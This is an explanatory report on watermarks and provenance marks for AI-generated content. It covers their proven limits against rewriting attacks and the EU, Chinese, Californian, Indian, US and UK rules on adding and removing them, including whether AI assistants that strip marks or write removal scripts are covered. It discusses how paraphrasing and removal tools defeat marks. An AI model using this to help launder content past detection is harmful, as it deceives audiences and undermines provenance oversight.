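Image watermarks don't have to cope with cases like "2 + 2 =", where only one answer is right, but their designers have to balance three other demands. The mark should be invisible, survive editing, and hold a payload, meaning a short message beyond the fact that the mark is there. A large visible stamp could easily do the last two, but both are harder when the mark has to be invisible. Gowal and colleagues relied mainly on human judges to assess picture quality because they found the automatic measures unreliable.

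Google built its SynthID image watermark to survive everyday changes such as compression, simple geometric changes and visual effects, which covers most of what a social platform does to an upload. For each type of change, Google set the limit of its tests by hand, at roughly the point where a picture looks heavily tampered with or its content has changed significantly. Averaged over many such changes, a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners had better picture quality and missed fewer marked images than the other methods tested, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Google ran this comparison on its own product, but OpenAI's decision to adopt SynthID for its images suggests that at least one competitor found the performance good enough.

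In 2022, Aaronson thought pixel-level watermarks were too easy to remove deliberately, and hoped to mark the underlying concept of a picture instead. Gowal and colleagues did work with pixels. They say that perfect security is impossible, and they aimed to make the most important attacks as difficult and expensive as they could.

### The limit on robustness

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no watermark can survive every determined rewrite. The proof assumes that the rewriter can judge the quality of a version and can make small changes that preserve that quality and together reach a wide enough range of the possible good versions.

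The proof requires the content to keep its quality, but its meaning can change. If removing the watermark leaves a student with a different essay that would get the same grade, the watermark has failed by the theorem's standard. Someone who needs to keep a particular text, such as a contract or a witness statement, can change much less, so the theorem applies less directly. Zhang and colleagues also accept that weaker watermarks are useful because they make misuse more expensive or inconvenient.

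*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions on three text watermarks and found that neither held up well. Even after hundreds of changes, a language model could always tell which original a text came from, so the edited texts had not moved nearly as far from their originals as the proof requires. The best automatic judge of quality agreed with people only about 77% of the time. Attempts to remove the watermark succeeded in 26% of cases, but that figure fell to about 10% once human reviewers checked whether the text had kept its quality.

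This is good evidence that removal was harder in practice than in theory, but that may change. None of the three watermarks was SynthID, and the best judge was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that both assumptions would become easier to satisfy as models improved, and models have improved a lot since. Both studies also concern people whose tools are weaker than the model that wrote the text. Someone with an equally capable model that adds no watermark could avoid the problem by having that model write the text from scratch.

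## What does European law ask of the companies that make generators?

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". This applies to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT as well as dedicated image generators, and to foreign companies if they put the system on the EU market.

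The article does not forbid anyone from removing a mark. The rules about removal are in the voluntary Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that sign it.

### A mark and a way to find it

The European Commission explains how it reads the article in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Under the guidelines, a provider that marks its output but offers no way to detect the mark does not comply. Anyone who may come across the content must have access to a detector that gives a result people can read.

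Article 50(2) sets four requirements for the marks and detectors together. They must be effective, meaning people can use them to tell the system's output from other content. They must be reliable, meaning the detector gives accurate results on unaltered content, and robust, meaning the results stay accurate after the content is altered, including by deliberate attacks. They must also be interoperable, meaning detection works across different companies' systems and marking techniques.

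Providers have to meet these requirements only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Providers are therefore not all in breach just because no watermark can survive every determined rewrite, as Zhang and colleagues proved. Under the guidelines, feasibility is objective, so a company can't use its own lack of engineers as an excuse. Providers don't have to adopt methods that are still experimental, but they have to keep up as the technology improves.

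The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* turns the law's requirements into specific marks. Images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark.

The Code exempts "very short text", meaning text under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), from watermarking. Longer text needs a watermark, even though detection may be less reliable than for very long text. In return, signatories may for now restrict their text detectors to verified experts, such as fact-checkers, researchers and regulators. The guidelines place single words, image captions and similar snippets outside Article 50(2). It is therefore unclear whether Article 50(2) covers a 120-token paragraph, which is longer than a caption but below the Code's threshold.

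### Which edits need a mark

Article 50(2) has three exceptions to its requirement that providers mark output. One covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. The other two apply where a system only assists with standard editing, or where it does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new.

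| What the system produces | Must the provider mark it? |
|---|---|
| Text with corrected grammar and spelling, or minor stylistic polishing | No |
| A translation of a text | No |
| A summary of a text | Yes |
| A paraphrase that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes |
| A photo with minor cropping or colour correction | No |
| A photo with a person added or removed, if that changes its meaning | Yes |
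| Source code | No |

According to the law firm Covington, the draft guidelines of May 2026 counted translations among the substantive changes that require marking. The final version moved them into the standard editing exemption. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), says this broadened the exceptions.

The change makes sense if the test is whether the meaning stays the same. But an AI translator can then turn a marked article into an unmarked one without any provider breaking the Act. Anthropic does more than the guidelines require by watermarking Claude's translations.

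The rule on rewriting is less clear. Under the guidelines' general definition, editing stops being standard when substantial changes affect the content's "meaning, style or intent". Their example of rewriting that needs a mark refers to changes in "style, structure and meaning". *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, by the law firm William Fry, treats a change to any one of those three as enough to require a mark.

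The choice between "and" and "or" matters greatly for laundering. Someone who asks an AI system to reword an essay so that nobody can tell where it came from usually wants to keep the meaning and change the style. If all three elements have to change before marking is required, the system may return the new version unmarked, but if a change of style is enough, the provider has to mark it.

The second reading has more support in the text. The guidelines use "or" when they define each of the two editing exceptions, and their example contrasts rewriting with "mere grammatical and minor stylistic correction", which suggests that anything more extensive needs a mark. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

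The editing exceptions apply to individual outputs. If a chatbot writes essays and also corrects commas in users' letters, its provider must mark the essays but not the letters. Sorting every answer this way would be difficult, but a provider can avoid the problem by marking everything. The exceptions remove only the duty to add a mark, and they do not obviously release a signatory of the Code from its separate commitment to keep metadata already in a file.

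### What agents have to mark

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as opening files, browsing websites or sending messages. The European Commission says that providers must mark the text, images, audio and video that an agent generates for people to see or hear. It says they do not have to mark the agent's intermediate reasoning, its web requests, or messages to other agents that no person reads.

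Suppose a user asks an agent to get an AI-made picture ready for a website. The agent resizes the picture, losing its Content Credential, and uploads the result. None of these actions needs a mark. The final picture may not need a new one either, because resizing is a technical edit. Article 50(2) would then allow the agent to publish the picture without its credential, although a signatory's agent should have tried to keep it. If the agent had generated the picture itself, the uploaded version would need a mark.

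Similarly, because source code is excluded, the provider has no duty to mark a script that an agent writes to remove marks.

Agents have another duty under Article 50(1), which covers systems that interact directly with people. According to the guidelines, an agent that makes a booking or negotiates a contract must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. This duty would still apply if one of the agent's emails lost its watermark.

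### Dates, fines and the first days of enforcement

Article 50(2) has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, granted the extension. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU published the law on 24 July, and it was to enter into force three days later, less than a week before the original deadline.

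The guidelines were late too. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) approved their content on 20 July, but said they would apply only after formal adoption, once every language version was ready. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

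Providers don't have to mark content their systems generated before 2 August. Older systems could also lawfully produce unmarked content during the extension. So a great deal of AI-made content in circulation has no mark, even though nobody removed one or broke the law.

A provider that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €300,000. Authorities should consider, among other things, whether the breach was intentional. They may reduce the fine for a company that has implemented the Code.

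The 7% maximum that some reports gave belongs to a different rule. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent also took effect on 2 December. Breaking that ban can cost up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

A Chinese news report from the same day, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), describes Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, as the first national enforcement body of its kind in the EU. The office can inspect companies, order them to fix problems or stop using a system, and impose fines. The report adds that common European standards for marking and interoperable detection are unfinished, so companies don't yet know exactly which standard to follow in some situations. It mentions no investigation or fine for missing marks, but it appeared on the first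 day of the full duty, so this is little evidence of how strict the authorities will be.

The AI Office, rather than national offices like Poland's, will supervise the best-known chatbots. The Office, which is part of the European Commission, is responsible when the same company provides both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, as with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Anyone with grounds to think a provider has broken the rules can file a complaint.

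### Who signed the Code

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, up from about 190 at the end of July. The European Commission lists 103 signatories to the section for providers and 219 to the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek news sites.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the providers' section. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is not on the list of signatories. Neither are Amazon, the image company Midjourney or the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

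A company that does not sign the Code must still mark its output under Article 50(2) and show that its method meets the four requirements. The European Commission expects such companies to compare their measures with the Code's and explain how theirs comply, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. For signatories, authorities will focus on whether they have followed the Code.

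The difference is greater for removal. Article 50(2) covers adding marks and making them detectable, but not preserving marks that other companies have added. xAI has made no commitment under the Code to keep those marks, to forbid users to remove them, or to refrain from offering removal tools.

### What signatories promise about removal

These commitments are in Measure 1.2 of the Code of Practice, titled "Non-removal of markings". Companies must use "best efforts" to retain existing metadata. For example, if a user uploads a picture with a Content Credential and asks for a brighter version, the system should carry the AI record over into the new file.

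Software that brightens a picture has to add a new record that matches the result, so an exception for legitimate processing is needed. The Code allows changes that are necessary to keep the metadata accurate and functional. It also allows specific legitimate processing, such as security audits and research. A researcher who tests whether platforms notice missing metadata could rely on this exception more easily than someone who simply dislikes the AI label.

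Signatories must also forbid users and other third parties from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata marks. They can put this prohibition in their usage policy, their terms and conditions or the system's documentation. The same exceptions apply. The Code acknowledges that signatories can't guarantee that users will obey, and it does not hold signatories responsible if users don't.

Providers of free and open-source systems need only say in the documentation that leaving metadata alone is best practice, because a binding prohibition could conflict with a licence that lets people modify the software freely. Someone who downloads an open-weight model from a signatory may therefore only be advised to leave metadata alone, while a user of a commercial chatbot is required to.

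The last commitment, not to supply or promote tools whose purpose is circumvention, covers both watermarks and metadata. The rule for users covers only metadata. Signatories with a commercial product must therefore forbid users from deleting a Content Credential, but they need not forbid rewording a passage to remove its watermark, though an individual company's terms can go further.

The difference probably exists because a system usually can't detect another company's text watermark, and a ban on removing one would be hard to separate from a ban on ordinary rewriting.

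Measure 3.3 of the Code, on robustness, requires signatories to make their marks and detectors withstand paraphrasing and "translation cycles" as far as is technically feasible, as well as compression and the printing and rescanning of a page. Signatories therefore have to plan for ordinary rewriting as an engineering problem, and can't blame their users whenever it removes a watermark. For malicious behaviour, signatories choose which attacks to test based on what seems plausible in practice.

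### Does a chatbot have the "purpose" of removing marks?

A general assistant that removes marks on request could fall under the commitment about tools, depending on what "purpose" means. The guidelines' chapter on marking does not discuss removal tools, so companies have to work this out from the Code's wording.

On a narrow reading, a tool's purpose is whatever its maker designed and sells it for. People use a general assistant to write, translate, plan and program, so it isn't a circumvention tool just because it can also erase a mark. A rule against every tool capable of circumvention would also cover photo editors and translation software. Measure 3.3 fits this reading, since it assumes that people will put marked content through ordinary paraphrasing and translation.

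On a broader reading, whether the commitment applies depends on what the assistant does for the user. The AI Act defines a general-purpose system as one that can serve "a variety of purposes", and removing marks could be one of them. A provider that knows its assistant will remove the marks from any file on request, and leaves that function in place, gives users much the same service as a dedicated remover. The narrow reading would also let a company avoid the commitment by putting a removal tool inside a chatbot.

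The narrow reading is more convincing for an assistant as a whole, because otherwise "purpose" would add almost nothing to "capability". The broader reading is more convincing for particular features, such as a button labelled "remove AI watermark", whose purpose is obvious whatever else the product does. A signatory that advertised its assistant as good at removing marks would also have trouble reconciling that with its promise not to promote such tools.

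On either reading, deleting a Content Credential on request, without one of the legitimate reasons, is hard to reconcile with the Code. A signatory has already promised best efforts to retain recognisable metadata when its system transforms a file. Even if it argues that the user is the one who intentionally removes the record, it would be helping with something it has to forbid in its own terms.

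Neither the retention commitment nor the ban that applies to users covers watermarks. If the narrow reading is right, a signatory's assistant can reword a passage for a user who openly wants to remove the watermark, and the company has probably broken no commitment. The company would still have to mark the new version wherever Article 50(2) requires it.

A script written to strip watermarks has only that purpose, even if the assistant that writes it may have many. The Code prohibits placing such a tool "on the market", a phrase that EU product law uses for commercial supply. It is debatable whether giving a script to one paying user in a private chat counts. A provider that wanted to follow the purpose of the commitment would refuse to supply the script.

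### Why most removal tools fall outside the Act

The independent developers who released removal tools after Anthropic's announcement have no commitments under the Code unless they signed it. The AI Act doesn't bind most of them either, because Article 50 applies to providers and deployers of AI systems, and a program that only deletes metadata from a file can be ordinary software with no AI. The European Commission also says that makers of free and open-source components have no duties under Article 50 if the components are not themselves AI systems.

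The duty to mark does apply to a tool that uses AI to produce a new version of the content, because it covers systems that alter existing content, whether a person or an AI made the original. The tool's developer becomes a provider by putting it on the EU market under their own name, even if it is free. An open-source licence doesn't exempt the developer, since Article 50 applies to complete open-source AI systems.

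An online service that rewrites chatbot essays to make them sound human must put a machine-readable mark on the result if it changes their style and structure enough to go beyond standard editing. The law then requires the company to add the kind of signal that its customers are paying it to remove. If the service runs on another company's model, it may rely on that model's watermark, but it remains responsible for showing that the output complies.

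AI tools that remove marks from images have a better argument for exemption. Under the guidelines, whether an alteration is substantial depends partly on whether it changes the content's meaning, style or intent. Removing a watermark changes none of these if the picture looks the same afterwards. The tool's maker could claim that the alteration is too minor to require a mark, and this claim is stronger when the tool preserves the picture better. An authority might answer that the technical exemptions for sharpening photos and removing red-eye were never meant to cover mark removal, but the guidelines contain no such limit.

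Private users of these tools have no duties under Article 50. Businesses have some, although removing a mark is not itself a breach. An advertising agency that strips the metadata from a deepfake of a celebrity must still tell the audience that the picture is artificial when it publishes the picture. A newspaper that uses AI to write about a matter of public interest must also disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

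## What do other countries forbid, and whom do they bind?

China forbids anyone to remove an AI mark maliciously or to supply tools for doing so. California and India impose duties on companies, mainly those that make generators or run platforms, and have no comparable rule for a private person who removes a mark from a file. The closest rules in US federal law and British law concern copyright and hacking, and neither set fits the removal of AI marks well.

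### A ban that covers everyone

China's labelling rules have applied since 1 September 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an English translation of all 14 articles, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). Article 3 covers text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. It distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are in the file's data. Article 5 requires providers to put an implicit label in the metadata, with their name or code and a reference number for the content. It encourages watermarks but doesn't require them.

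Article 10 forbids any organisation or individual to "maliciously" delete, alter, forge or conceal these labels, or to provide tools or services that help others do so. It has no exception for free software or for developers who never dealt with the generator's maker. An AI assistant that deletes a label at a user's request could be providing such a service if the user's aim is malicious.

The rules don't define "maliciously". The term surely covers a seller who deletes a label to pass off an AI picture as a photo of real goods, but not a translator who loses one by accident. A novelist who deletes a label because she thinks it exaggerates how much AI contributed is a harder case. She acts deliberately but defrauds nobody, and Article 10 doesn't specify whether deliberate removal alone counts as malicious.

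Whether China's rule covers a toolmaker may depend on how the tool is advertised. *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (熊, 2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily investigation, quotes the lawyer Chen Qiugu on sellers who present removal tools as ordinary photo editors. Chen argues that a seller who promises to defeat AI detection has gone well beyond general editing software and shows malicious intent. This is close to the "purpose" test in the EU's Code of Practice, but the Chinese rule applies to people whether or not they have signed up to it.

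Users in China can lawfully get AI-generated content without a visible label. Article 9 lets a provider supply it on request, once the service agreement has made the user's labelling duties and responsibility clear. The provider must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The exception covers only explicit labels, so the metadata label must stay. If the user later posts the content online, Article 10 requires them to declare that AI made it.

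Article 13 sets no fines of its own and leaves punishment to the internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities under other laws. The penalty therefore depends on what else the person did. According to Chen, someone who supplies a removal tool knowing that others use it to commit fraud, spread rumours or forge evidence could, in serious cases, be guilty of assisting criminal activity on information networks.

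### What China has enforced

Most known cases concern content that never had a proper label. TechNode (2026) reported that in February 2026, Chinese regulators penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called this the first major enforcement action that China had disclosed since labelling became mandatory.

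In April, Chinese regulators summoned the operators of three ByteDance AI products, the video editor CapCut, the character app Catbox and the generator Dreamina, for failing to label AI content effectively (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists the consequences as regulatory inquiries, orders to fix the problems, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible.

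The national internet regulator began targeting removal itself on 30 April, when it launched a four-month campaign against misuse of AI. The campaign's priorities included tutorials on removing AI labels and services that remove them. 熊 reported that by late June the authorities had acted against a number of people who shared tutorials or sold tools. 熊 also found dozens of removal tools still openly on sale on a second-hand marketplace, mostly for between 1 and 10 yuan.

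The campaign's totals are large, but they don't show how many cases involved a deleted label. In its first phase, regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts and had over 1,300 AI-related goods taken off sale, according to 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives later totals of 5.61 million items removed and action against more than 49,000 accounts. Both sets of figures combine different kinds of misuse, including false information, impersonation and vulgar content.

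### Providers in California

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's marking duty. The state passed it in 2024 as SB 942, extended it in 2025 with AB 853, and rewrote much of it on 30 September 2026 with SB 1000, which took effect immediately, so many summaries of the Act are out of date.

The final text of SB 1000, as published by CalMatters (2026), requires a hidden mark in any image, video or audio that a provider's system creates or alters. The mark must record the provider, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". These duties, in section 22757.3 of California's Business and Professions Code, apply as far as they are technically feasible.

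Signed metadata alone would probably not satisfy this requirement, since platforms can remove it during ordinary processing. But the mark may convey its information through a link to a permanent website, so a watermark that holds only a short identifier could be enough if it leads to the full record. Young and colleagues studied this combination at Microsoft.

No current marking method is strictly permanent, and the lawmakers knew this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of a June draft, includes a statement in which the bill's author concedes that some methods can't yet withstand deliberate attacks or certain kinds of file conversion. Under the feasibility clause, a provider isn't in breach merely because a skilled person removed its mark.

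Accounts of the Act disagree about whether it covers text. *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as requiring watermarks and a detector for AI-generated text. The statute's definition of a generative AI system mentions text, but the duties to mark content and to offer a checking tool cover only images, video and audio. According to LexBlog, legislators removed the word "text" from the operative provisions. California therefore doesn't require a watermark like the one in Claude's text.

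SB 1000 also abolished the threshold of one million monthly users. A tool that uses generative AI to redraw a picture without its watermark is a generative system, so its maker is now a provider under the Act even if only a few hundred people use the tool. The maker must put a hidden mark on the redrawn picture unless the change is a "minor modification".

California's Act defines minor modifications by a list: changes to brightness, contrast or colour, sharpening, saturating, resizing, scaling, cropping, converting the file format, and removing noise from audio. Removing a watermark isn't on the list. In the EU, the maker of a watermark-removal tool can argue that a picture which looks the same hasn't been substantially altered, but that argument is much harder to make under California's list.

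A simple program that deletes metadata contains no generative AI, so its maker has no duty to mark anything. Edwards notes that the Act has no criminal provisions for individual developers.

California also has no equivalent of the promise in the EU's Code of Practice to keep marks that other companies added. If an AI assistant converts a picture to another format and the picture loses its Content Credential, the assistant's provider hasn't broken any Californian rule. The provider doesn't have to add a new mark either, because conversion counts as a minor modification.

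A provider that breaks the Act owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A breach that lasts a year would cost about $1.8 million if each day counts as only one violation. For a large AI company, this is far less than the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover. Only the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for the penalty.

Systems designed mainly as assistive technology for people with disabilities are exempt until 2029. A provider that falsely claims this exemption owes $50,000 per violation, again counted daily, which should discourage removal services from presenting themselves as accessibility tools.

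### Licensees and sites that host models

A company that licenses a generator from its provider could switch off marking for every picture, which would be far more effective than stripping files one by one. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, the original Act required the provider to bind licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to add hidden marks. If the provider learned that a licensee had disabled this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours.

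SB 1000 replaced mandatory revocation with a longer procedure. The provider must tell licensees about their duties when it grants the licence. Once the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report which it did. If the licensee does not report, or its report shows that it did neither, the provider must inform the Attorney General.

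A licensee who broke the marking by mistake can now fix it and keep the licence, but one who did it on purpose may gain up to a week, since the two deadlines total 168 hours. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that providers don't have to monitor or investigate what licensees do, so the procedure may never start unless someone complains.

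The procedure is of little use for open-weight models, because the provider often doesn't know who has downloaded and altered one. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) regulates the websites that distribute these models. From 1 January 2027, section 22757.3.2 forbids a site that offers model weights or source code to Californians to "knowingly make available" a generative system that doesn't add the required marks.

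If someone uploads an image model with its watermarking disabled, the site must therefore withdraw the model once it learns of the change. The site can probably keep a text-only model, because the Act doesn't require marks on text. It can also keep a script that only deletes metadata, since the script isn't a generative AI system. The penalty is again $5,000 per violation, but the clause that counts each day as a separate violation doesn't mention hosting sites or licensees.

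### Platforms

California's most direct restriction on stripping provenance data will apply to platforms. From 1 January 2027, section 22757.3.1 will cover social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and stand-alone search engines with more than two million unique monthly users. They must check content for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, show users what they find and let users inspect it. As far as technically feasible, they must not "knowingly strip" that data or its digital signature.

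These duties address the loss of marks that the Washington Post and Rijsbosch and colleagues found when they posted marked files. They cover C2PA records, but probably not proprietary watermarks. The ban on stripping doesn't cover data that could reasonably be linked to a particular user, so a platform can delete a photographer's location for privacy and keep the record of AI use.

The Act gives the platform some choice in how it displays the record, which helps because compression breaks the match with the hash. The platform can show the data itself, offer a download with the record attached, or link to a copy of the record elsewhere.

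A user can defeat this system by removing the record before uploading, because the platform then has no data to find or preserve. China requires more of its platforms. Article 6 of its rules requires a warning when the metadata identifies content as AI-made, when only the user says so, or when the platform detects traces of AI. In the last case, the warning must say that the content is suspected to be AI-made. The platform must also add its own record to the file's metadata, so stripping the original label doesn't relieve it of its duty.

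California hopes to make missing records more informative by marking genuine photographs too. Cameras and phones that manufacturers first produce for sale in the state from 2028 must offer a hidden record of the device and the time, switched on by default. The Assembly committee describes the plan as labelling AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real" and displaying both labels prominently. People will keep using older cameras for many years, and during that time a missing record won't be good evidence that someone removed it.

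India's rules are stricter about removal than California's. The government announced amendments to its IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect on 20 February, according to Mondaq. Online intermediaries that let people create or share synthetic content must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata, including a unique identifier, where technically feasible. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that they must also not enable anyone to modify, suppress or remove these marks, and SCC Online (2026) likewise describes this as a duty on the platform.

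This wording covers an AI picture service that offers a button for deleting its own label. Google's switch for turning off the visible logo in Gemini would be hard to defend in India, which may explain why Google makes an exception for countries that require a visible mark. The rule doesn't forbid users from deleting a label with software on their own computers. It probably doesn't bind the maker of that software either, unless the maker runs an online service that counts as an intermediary.

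How "enable" applies to ordinary editing is less certain. MediaNews4U (2026) reports that the rules don't treat content as synthetic merely because of routine edits that leave its meaning intact, or because of translation and other accessibility improvements. Cropping a genuine photograph therefore creates no duty to label it. The exclusion doesn't make clear whether a service may offer a cropping tool that can cut the label off an AI-made picture. A strict reading of "enable" would prohibit many editing tools, so an authority would more likely look at whether the service offered label removal as a feature.

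Accounts of the Indian rules also conflict on whether they cover text. Mondaq includes AI-generated text, while the law firm Remfry & Sagar's *INDIA* (2026) describes the rules as covering audio-visual content. The narrower description is more likely to be right, since the amendments define synthetic information in terms of audio and visual material that appears real.

Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask users to declare synthetic content and use technical measures to check those declarations. According to Hogan Lovells, a large platform that knowingly permits content that breaks the rules counts as having failed in its due diligence. Under Indian law, it can then lose its protection from liability for what its users post, which could cost a large social network much more than a fixed fine.

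### Copyright law in the United States

Section 1202 of the US copyright code prohibits anyone, including private users, from removing copyright management information, such as an author's name. Its purpose is to protect copyright owners, though it can look like a ban on removing AI marks because it applies to everyone.

Suppose someone generates a picture of a flooded street, deletes the record that AI made it and posts it as news. The record named the software and described the picture as AI-made, but it didn't name an author or owner, so it probably wasn't copyright management information. Section 1202 also requires a link to infringement, and the post can deceive its viewers without infringing anyone's copyright. The picture itself might not be copyrighted, because US law protects only works with a human author.

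The result could change if the Content Credential also named a photographer whose picture AI had edited. Deleting the whole record in order to copy the photograph might then violate section 1202, because it would remove the photographer's name, not because it would remove the AI entry. Section 1202 doesn't ban tools for removing this information, and section 1201's ban on circumvention tools covers only digital locks.

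US senators from both parties introduced the COPIED Act in 2024 and again in April 2025. It would forbid anyone to knowingly remove or disable provenance information to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice, and it includes a separate ban that applies to large platforms. Because of the condition about deception, the bill would cover a seller who passes off AI pictures as photos of real goods, but not a novelist who deletes a label she considers unfair. It will lapse if it isn't enacted by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

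### Hacking law in the United Kingdom

Edwards, a law professor, says that making a removal tool might be a crime under section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act. That section covers people who make or supply a tool intending it to be used for hacking, and people who supply one believing it is likely to be used that way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

She thinks the offence probably doesn't apply, partly because intent would be hard to prove and partly because every text editor can strip metadata. A more basic obstacle is that section 3A depends on a further offence, such as gaining unauthorised access to a computer or impairing its operation. A person who removes a watermark from her own file on her own laptop does neither. The section would better fit a tool that broke into a provider's servers to steal a watermarking key or delete the provider's logs.

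Even if a case met these conditions, prosecutors would have to decide whether prosecuting was in the public interest. Edwards suspects the decision would depend on whether the developer earned money from the tool. She also expects removal to matter as evidence in other cases. A trader accused of misleading customers with AI pictures would find it hard to explain why he had first removed their watermarks.

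The UK may yet adopt rules of its own. In March 2026 the government was considering mandatory AI labels, according to Indicator.

### Who can be punished for stripping

| Place | Who can be punished | For what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Anyone, including users and toolmakers | Malicious removal, or supplying tools or services for it | Depends on other laws |
| California | Large platforms, from January 2027 | Knowingly stripping provenance data that follows a common standard | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
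| California | Licensees | Disabling a generator's marking, then neither repairing it nor stopping after notice | $5,000 per violation |
| California | Sites that host models, from January 2027 | Knowingly offering a generator that doesn't add the required marks | $5,000 per violation |
| India | Online intermediaries | Enabling the removal of labels or metadata | Possible loss of protection from liability for users' content |
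| US federal law | Anyone | Removing ownership information to help or conceal infringement, which rarely covers AI marks | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation in civil cases |
| United Kingdom | Probably nobody under the Computer Misuse Act, unless hacking is involved | Making or supplying hacking tools | Up to two years in prison |

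## What legitimate reasons do people have for removing marks or rewording text?

Outside China, a private person who removes an AI mark usually breaks no law, and many people who want one removed don't intend to deceive anyone. They may want to protect their privacy, fear that readers will misunderstand the mark, or need a page translated.

Not all of these reasons require removing the mark itself. One test is whether the person would still have a problem if the content carried only an accurate, anonymous statement that AI was involved. If not, the problem comes from other data or a badly worded mark, and the AI-origin mark can stay.

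### Privacy

The human rights organisation WITNESS supports provenance technology but worries about the other information that provenance records contain. Its *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (July 2026) uses seven scenarios to explore how these records could expose people.

Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes a scenario about a fictional documentary filmmaker whose distributors abroad require software that supports C2PA. She enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. The software then attaches her account details to every file she exports, unless she turns this off in an advanced menu that she has never opened. Months later she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but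 the file includes her name, even though she never used AI.

Removing her name would solve her problem, and C2PA allows software to redact a single assertion. WITNESS proposed a similar general rule in its comments on a draft of the EU's Code of Practice. Companies would have to keep data about the tools, models and operations that produced the content. They would leave out data that links the content to individuals, source files or identifying circumstances, unless the person with rights over that data chose to include it. WITNESS also wanted an explicit exception to the Code's rule against removing metadata. A company could delete personal information if the person concerned asked or the record didn't need it, but would have to leave all other provenance data intact.

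A mark can show that AI made something without identifying the person who used it, and Anthropic says this is true of Claude's watermark. This is a good answer to someone who wants a mark removed because they fear it identifies them.

That answer is less complete where the law requires more detail. California's hidden marks must include the time and a unique identifier, and China's metadata labels need a reference number for the content. Neither names the user, but a provider that keeps records could match the number to an account, and a government could demand those records. Times also become revealing when someone collects enough of them. WITNESS describes a state that maps an activist photographer's movements from months of published work, even though no single file is sensitive. These are arguments for shorter records and stricter limits on who can look them up, but they don't require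 hiding the fact that AI was involved.

Another WITNESS scenario is harder to reconcile with the organisation's own rule, because data about a tool also identifies people. A human rights group removes its name from footage of war crimes, but the record still shows which tool signed the footage. The group has openly signed other material with the same tool, which few people in the region use. The state compares the two and identifies the group.

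Naming a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would barely narrow the search, so this danger mainly affects people who use specialised software. Better signatures could reduce it. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) explores methods that range from pseudonyms to full anonymity. One would let a photographer prove that she works for a news agency without the agency being able to tell which photographer she is. Until ordinary tools offer this, someone in danger may have to delete the whole record. If the footage is a genuine recording, deleting the record removes evidence that it is authentic but doesn't hide any use of AI. If AI did alter it, for instance to disguise a witness's face, the group can say so in a caption.

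### Marks that suggest too much

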